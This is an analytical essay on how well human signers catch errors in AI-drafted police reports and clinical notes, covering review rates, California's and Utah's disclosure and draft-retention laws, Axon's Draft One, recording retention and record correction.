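A signer's memory is a useful check only if the draft hasn't altered it. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, 432 people read an accurate summary of an incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details.

The false details significantly impaired people's memory of what they had read the day before. They also affected how people perceived the incident, especially among participants who identified strongly with the police. This matters for review because officers may identify with the police even more strongly than members of the public who do.

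As safeguards, the experiment had people look for errors in the report and showed them body-camera footage. These were "largely effective" according to the published abstract, but the earlier conference abstract reported only partial protection. Either result is a reason to tell officers to look for mistakes instead of just reading the draft, and to let them see the video. The experiment also suggests that officers should write down the main facts before they open the draft, although it did not test that.

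If an officer has absorbed a false detail from the software's account, their signature will seem to confirm that account independently, even though their memory came partly from it.

### How many wrong records remain

If a share p of drafts is wrong, and reviewers fully correct a share c of those, then:

share of records still wrong = p × (1 − c)

In the three-scribe audit, 31.3% of notes had at least one error, or 24.8% if invented identities and dates are not counted. There is no good measurement of c for clinicians who sign notes of their own visits, so the table uses values from the studies above.

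| Assumed share of faulty drafts corrected | Still wrong if p = 31.3% | Still wrong if p = 24.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody reads the draft | 31.3% | 24.8% |
| 33.4%, as for replies to patients | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| 50.4%, as for omissions with the source open | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| 83%, as for the invented splint in the discharge draft | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Of 1,000 AI drafts, 313 would contain errors. At the catch rate from the planted-error study, review would correct 105 of them. If all 1,000 notes were then signed, 208 of them, or about one in five, would still contain an error.

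If used carelessly, the formula underestimates how many notes will still be faulty after review, because many faulty notes have more than one error. Suppose each faulty note has two errors, and the clinician has a one-in-three chance of catching each, independently. The clinician will then catch both errors in only one faulty note in nine. If 31.3% of drafts are faulty, 27.8% will still have at least one error after review.

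Treating c, the share of faulty notes that clinicians correct, as fixed is also risky. Suppose a scribe makes errors in 30% of its notes and clinicians correct half of the faulty ones, leaving 15% of the records wrong. The vendor then cuts the error rate to 20%. If clinicians relax because the notes look better, and correct only a quarter of the faulty ones, 15% of the records are still wrong. Nobody has shown that c usually falls this much, but a lower error rate in the scribe's notes doesn't guarantee better records.

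Only some of the errors in the 31.3% could do serious harm. Physicians at Davis thought 5.3% of the notes they judged had an error that could. To get that below 1%, reviewers would have to correct at least 81% of the notes with a potentially serious error.

### Responsibility without time

There is a good case for keeping the signature even if signers catch only a third of the errors. Professions have long relied on it, and it gives a patient or a defendant a person to question. Someone who could lose their licence over a false record has a reason to read it. Without a signature, the clinic could blame the vendor for a wrongly recorded allergy, the vendor could blame the microphone, and the patient would have nobody to hold to account.

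One objection is that signing now mainly decides who takes the blame. Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the idea that AI text is only a draft until a clinician approves it. He argues that if clinicians lack the time or suitable software to review the text, calling it a draft may do more to make them answer for the AI's errors than to control the AI. In Britain, the expectation of review also helps keep most AI scribes outside medical-device law, so the regulator relies on a check whose success rate it doesn't measure.

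This criticism is hard to dismiss because checking takes so long. Clinicians in the Swedish study estimated that the scribe cut their documentation time from 6.7 to 4.7 minutes per note. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians spent over 11 minutes comparing each summary with its source and still missed half the omissions. A clinician who was at the visit would need less time, and some of the documents in that study were long hospital records. But thoroughly checking every note against its source would probably still take longer than the scribe saves.

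Employers may also use the saved time for something else. One manager in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study wanted to see whether AI would let social workers go from one home visit a day to two, Professional Social Work Magazine reports. The institute warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the tools' inaccuracies. Doubling the visits would double the records each social worker must answer for without giving them more time to check each one.

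Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the signer usually isn't the only one at risk in a lawsuit. Professional discipline is more personal, because a regulator can suspend the social worker who signed a false record but not the manager who doubled the number of visits or the company that wrote the software.

A signature is a sensible way to make someone answerable for a record, but it is weak evidence that the record is accurate. The threat of blame improves records only if the signer can find and correct errors. The employer decides how much time the signer has to check the draft, and the vendor decides how easy the draft is to check, so holding the signer alone responsible is unfair and not very effective.

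### Making review work better

A link from each sentence to the matching moment in the recording would make checking much faster. Without such links, some officials in the Home Office's asylum pilot saved little time. A link from the aspirin allergy would take the clinician to an unintelligible answer, which should be enough to get the line deleted. A link from the splint might lead to the moment when the clinician proposed a thumb spica, and anyone who stopped listening there would think the note was right, so the clip has to include the change of mind.

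Links can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. Bedi and colleagues tested a tool that marks both sentences in the summary that the source may not support and sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. In a randomised comparison of 75 reviews, the share of omissions flagged by either the clinician or the software rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

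It is unclear how much of this apparent improvement reached the finished summaries. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. An automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the tool's marks. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the tool had marked them. So the tool may have shown clinicians missing facts without getting those facts into the record. The amount of marked text is another problem. In the main tests, the tool marked 29% of the sentences in conversations but 62% in one set of hospital records, which is close to asking the clinician to reread the whole source.

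The software could also make the clinician confirm high-risk items, such as allergies and doses, one by one. Having the clinician enter the allergies before seeing the draft, with the software pointing out any difference, would be a better test than a box beside "aspirin allergy", which people will soon tick as automatically as they sign. That takes extra work, so it makes sense only for a few items. Even if it caught every allergy and medication error in the three-scribe audit, at least 23% of the notes would still have some other error. The notes would still be safer, because a wrong drug can do much more harm than a wrong date.

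Delays before signing are easy to add but may achieve little. Clinicians using the Swedish scribe already have to wait through a mandatory review period before they can transfer a note, but the study didn't test whether this improved the notes. A timer can show that the draft was open for a minute, but not that the clinician read it. Longer delays could do harm, because a clinician who signs the next day has forgotten more of the visit. People in the police-report experiment also picked up false details from a report they read a day after the original account. A better rule is probably to block signing for a few seconds and then expect it the same day.

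A second reader can find errors that the first has accepted, as the senior physicians did with the hospital summaries. If the second reader catches a share d of the remaining faulty notes and reads a share s of all notes, then:

share of records still wrong = p × (1 − c) × (1 − s × d)

Suppose 20.8% of signed notes are faulty, and a second reader checks one note in 20 and catches half of the faulty ones among those checked. The share of faulty notes falls only to 20.3%. Checking every note would reduce it to 10.4%, but few clinics could afford that. They could reserve full second readings for records likely to matter in court, such as a report on whether a child should stay at home.

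Sampling is more useful for measuring how well people review. Suppose a clinic compares 200 first drafts and their signed versions with the recordings, and finds that 60 drafts were faulty and 40 of those were still faulty after signing. Its clinicians corrected one faulty draft in three. The clinic could give them an extra two minutes per note for a month, then take another sample to see whether they correct a larger share.

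## What must be kept so that a record can be checked?

A clinic can compare signed notes with their first drafts only if it kept the drafts, and it needs the recordings to know which version was right. A patient, defendant or parent who disputes a single record years later has the same problem. Somebody challenging the thumb-splint note would want six things:

| What to keep | Dispute it settles | In the splint case |
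|---|---|---|
| Recording | What did people say? | The clinician drops the splint and chooses a brace |
| Transcript | Did the speech recognition mishear? | Whether the word "not" is there |
| First draft | Did the software or the signer write the line? | Whether "Thumb spica applied" was there before anyone edited the note |
| Edit history | What did the signer change, and when? | Whether someone added the line after the patient complained |
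| Product version and settings | Does a published error rate apply to this record? | Which language model and note template the clinic was using |
| Signer's identity and time of signing | Who can answer questions about it? | Whether the signer was at the visit |

Comparing these items in pairs shows where an error began. An error that first appears in the transcript came from the speech recognition, one that first appears in the first draft came from the language model, and one that first appears in the signed note came from a person. The patient needs the recording most, because it can prove the note wrong whether software or a person made the error. A clinic deciding whether to retrain a clinician or complain to the vendor also needs the first draft. The draft note to Rule 707 would have judges ask what a system keeps and deletes, but it wouldn't require anyone to keep these items.

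### California's rule for police reports

California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 10, 2025, requires police to keep some of this material. The state's public defenders sponsored it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, said in his office's press release, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, that AI hallucinates at significant rates and that a police report can help decide whether someone loses their freedom.

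The law took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. It has five main parts:

- **Notice.** The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct".
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
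- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a log of who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report.
- **Status of drafts.** Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno, reported that the notice must appear at the bottom of each page, but the statute also allows it in the body of the text.

The rule on drafts matters when an officer testifies. Suppose the AI draft says that the suspect had a knife, and the officer corrects this to say that a neighbour reported one. Without the rule, a lawyer might present the draft as an earlier statement by the officer that contradicts the report. The rule is right to prevent this, because the officer never adopted the sentence. The defence should still be able to use the draft to show what the software wrote and what the officer changed, though the statute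 doesn't state this explicitly.

The requirement to keep the first draft is a compromise. An earlier version of the bill, published by the California Legislature, would have required agencies to keep every draft before the final report. With only the first draft and the final report, a lawyer can see what changed but not who changed it, when, or in what order. If an officer rejects the first draft and generates another, the statute doesn't require the agency to keep the second, even if the officer edited that one.

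The law's definition of AI is also fairly narrow, covering systems that draft narratives from camera footage or an officer's dictation. An officer who typed a sentence into ChatGPT and attached some photographs, as the immigration agent in the Chicago case did, might fall outside it. The section contains no penalty for losing a draft and no rule on whether a court should then exclude the report. California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF points out, so the drafts will mostly help defendants rather than researchers who want to measure error rates.

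### Utah and other states

Utah's law came before California's and requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in effect since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record that generative AI helped to create. The author must also certify that they read the document and reviewed it for accuracy. Utah's definition of generative AI is broad enough to include ChatGPT, so the law covers more tools and documents than California's does. But it doesn't require police to keep drafts or an audit trail, so a defendant can learn that AI wrote part of a report and have no way to find out which part.

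A second Utah bill would have made agencies state in their policies which of a product's safeguards they required, left off or let officers bypass. It passed the state Senate 28–0 in February 2026, but the House killed it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

In December 2025, EFF expected many more states to regulate or even ban AI police reports in the coming year, but few seem to have done so. Stateline found "at least two" states with such laws, and named California and Utah. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares California's law with broader AI laws in three other states. The Texas and Colorado laws it describes mostly cover banned uses, public notice and appeals, and wouldn't help a defendant find out who wrote a sentence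 in a police report. In *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, Wooten (2026) reported that New York was still holding hearings on November 30, 2026, when defence lawyers told legislators that police should have to disclose their use of AI.

### The dispute over Draft One

Axon's Draft One did not save the first draft when EFF published its investigation in July 2025, so it could not have complied with California's bill. Axon had deliberately designed it this way, and EFF quotes a product manager who said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers" and prosecutors. Another Axon executive argued that police had only ever kept the finished report, and that nobody requires officers using a word processor to save every version.

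EFF replied that a typed draft contains one person's work, while a Draft One report combines the work of an officer and a company's software. EFF has the better argument, because the AI's first draft is the only evidence of what the software contributed, while an officer's half-finished sentence rarely matters once they have replaced it. A saved draft can also protect honest officers. If an officer's testimony contradicts their report and they say the AI wrote the disputed line, the draft will show whether that is true.

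Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated a month before EFF's investigation, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with final reports and summarises the officer's corrections, deletions and additions. Axon removes personal details and may keep the summaries for up to seven years, though police departments can withdraw from the programme. Comparing the texts was therefore technically possible before any law required agencies to keep the drafts. The summaries might be the best existing evidence of what officers correct, but outsiders can't check them.

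Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature added since then, announced for December 2025, that saves the AI's text before the officer starts editing. Administrators can download the saved drafts, and the system logs each download and deletion. The audit trail also records the officer, the footage and the type of incident. If the software won't draft a report because the incident is a felony, and the officer relabels it as something less serious and tries again, the log will show that.

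The new feature still leaves several gaps:

- Draft retention is off by default, and only American agencies can use it.
- An optional setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the footage behind it. If the agency keeps the report for longer than the footage, using that setting would break California's rule. Axon warns agencies about this.
- If an agency redacts a narrative while partly sealing a case in Axon's records system, the software deletes the whole draft unless someone downloads it first.
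- Officers can type or dictate extra details before the software writes the draft. The log shows that they did so, but the system doesn't store what they said.

The last gap is the most serious. Suppose the draft says that the suspect clenched his fists, but nobody mentions this on the audio. The officer may have seen it and typed it in, or the software may have invented it. The first draft was supposed to separate the officer's contribution from the software's, but in this case it doesn't. Saving the typed notes would easily fix this. The log entries in Axon's guide also omit the language model's version, so a lawyer may not be able to tell whether a later test of the model applies to the report.

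There is little evidence of how agencies have responded. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds the state's requirements to the department's manual and requires the notice on every page. According to KVPR, police in Fresno use Draft One, which could already add disclosures and keep basic logs but had not saved first drafts. No published audit appears to show how many California agencies have turned on draft saving. An agency that copied the law into its manual but left draft saving off, as it is by default, would be breaking the law unless its officers saved their first drafts some other way.

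### Should clinics and councils keep recordings?

Police departments usually keep body-camera footage for months or years, but the AI's first drafts of their reports were lost. Clinics and councils may lose both the recording and the draft. Some AI scribes delete the audio as soon as the note is finished, and neither California's law nor Utah's covers these scribes.

There are good reasons to delete recordings. A recording of a medical visit contains far more than the note does, such as a relative's voice or a remark the patient regrets. Patients who agree to be recorded so that the clinic can write a note may not want the recording stored for six years, and they may say less about their drinking if they know it will be. In social work, a recording can put people in physical danger, because a violent partner who got the audio of a home visit could learn what the rest of the family had said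 about him.

Keeping recordings longer also increases the number that a single break-in could expose. A clinic that records 100 visits a day, 250 days a year, will hold 3,000 recordings if it keeps each one for 30 working days, and 150,000 if it keeps each one for six years.

British data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. If a clinic makes a recording only to produce a note, it should delete the recording once the note is done. But the same law requires personal data to be accurate, so a clinic could reasonably tell patients that it also keeps recordings to check its notes, and then keep them for as long as the checking takes.

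Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason for deletion. Axon's manager essentially gave this reason, and it would justify destroying any inconvenient evidence. Deletion can also hurt the organisation, because a clinic whose note omits a drug warning will have no recording to prove the doctor gave one. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. They can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume a lost recording was unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone has complained is therefore usually safe for the clinic, even if it leaves the patient with nothing to check the note against.

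Deleting the recording of a visit removes the source of an AI-drafted note, and the clinician may not remember the line in dispute. When clinicians wrote their own notes, they were the source, and a lawyer could question them about what they had written. Supporters of deletion can fairly say that patients are no worse off than before, since nobody used to record their visits, but those older notes did not depend on a recording.

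A recording can also be deleted long before someone needs to check the record made from it. In England, an adult usually has three years to start a claim for medical negligence, and councils normally have to keep the case record of a child in their care until the child's 75th birthday. If the council deleted the recording after a month, someone who reads their childhood file at 40 and finds themselves quoted saying something they never said can't check the quote against it.

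### Ways to keep less than everything

The simplest compromise is a fixed retention period that is long enough for people to notice errors. If the patient with the sore thumb sees another doctor after five weeks, a 30-day limit is too short, but a 90-day limit is long enough. The clinic should suspend deletion if the patient complains, asks for a correction or suffers serious harm. It also has to tell patients that the recording exists and when it will be deleted, so that they can ask to have it saved.

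A clinic with 10,000 visits a year could keep a random 2% of its recordings for longer, with the patients' consent, and use those 200 to measure how often its signed notes are wrong. But there is a 98% chance that the recording of any particular disputed visit won't be in the sample. Patients who refuse may also differ from those who agree, for example because they discuss more sensitive subjects, so the sample could miss the visits where errors do most harm.

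A clinic could also delete the audio and keep the transcript, which is less intrusive and easier to search. The transcript would expose the splint error, but not a misheard drug name.

Offering patients their own copy would let the clinic delete its recording without destroying the evidence. The clinic could keep a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the audio. Years later, it could use the code to check whether the patient's copy was genuine, and the code itself would reveal nothing about the conversation. This arrangement suits an ordinary medical visit much better than a child protection meeting, where giving one parent the recording could put someone else in danger.

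For routine visits, keeping all recordings for 90 days and a small sample for longer seems a reasonable balance. A record that may be used to decide where a child lives justifies keeping the recording at least until the court case and any appeal are over, with strict limits on who can listen to it. First drafts contain little that isn't already in the signed record, so an organisation can usually keep them as long as the record itself, as California's police must.

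### What a label should say

A label helps people find AI-drafted records. The police in Lafayette could not search for their Draft One reports, but the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure in each of its own. When EFF asked for them, the office searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Without a label or a usable log, an agency that learns of a fault in the software can't tell which old reports to recheck.

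An individual reader learns much less from labels. California's sentence is the same whether the AI wrote one line or the whole report. If every note in a clinic has the same footer, readers will soon ignore it. A more useful label would include the product and version, who reviewed the text and when, and whether a recording still exists and when it will be deleted. Someone who doubts the record would then know to act before that date.

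The label disclosing AI use also has to stay on the document. Axon lets agencies automatically add one to Draft One narratives as a header or footer, but officers can delete it before they submit the report. A lawyer who asks for the audit trail can still see that the officer used the software, but a judge who has only the report cannot.

### Correcting a record

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main American law on health information, lets patients ask for corrections to their medical records. The provider has 60 days to respond and can extend that once by 30 days. It can refuse if it decides that the record is accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. British data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally within a month, and to have incomplete data completed.

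Both rights are much stronger when there is a recording. If a note lists an aspirin allergy that the patient never mentioned, the patient can ask the clinic to play the audio. If the audio is gone, the clinic initially decides whether to believe the patient's memory or a signed note from the day of the visit. A clinic that deletes its recordings should give more weight to the patient's account, especially for the kinds of error its scribe is known to make.

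A corrected record should still show the original text. If a doctor withheld aspirin because a note listed a false allergy, a later reader needs to see the original note to understand why. The safest method is to mark the wrong line, keep it readable, and add the correction beside it with a name and date, because a correction at the bottom of a long note is easy to miss.

### When other documents copy the error

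By the time a patient spots the false allergy, it may be in a referral letter, a hospital record and a pharmacy's files. Suppose the note is copied into three documents, and each of those is copied into three more, making 12 copies. If each copy has an 80% chance of being corrected, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 are corrected is about 7%.

The organisation that made a record has some legal duty to pass on corrections. Under HIPAA, a provider that accepts a correction must make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's harm. British organisations must tell everyone they disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Neither rule helps much unless someone has recorded who received the note.

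Copies also make an error look better supported than it is. A doctor who sees the allergy in three places may assume there were three separate reports, when all three entries came from one inaudible answer. Copying also usually drops the label, since a doctor who pastes a line into a letter is unlikely to include the footer.

AI scribes can make this worse if they read a patient's earlier records while drafting a new note. The scribe would copy the allergy from the file, and a faithfulness check that treated the file as a source would accept it. To prevent this, the software could store each allergy and diagnosis with a link to the visit where it first appeared, and keep that link in every copy. A doctor could then see that all three entries go back to one AI-drafted note, and ask the patient.
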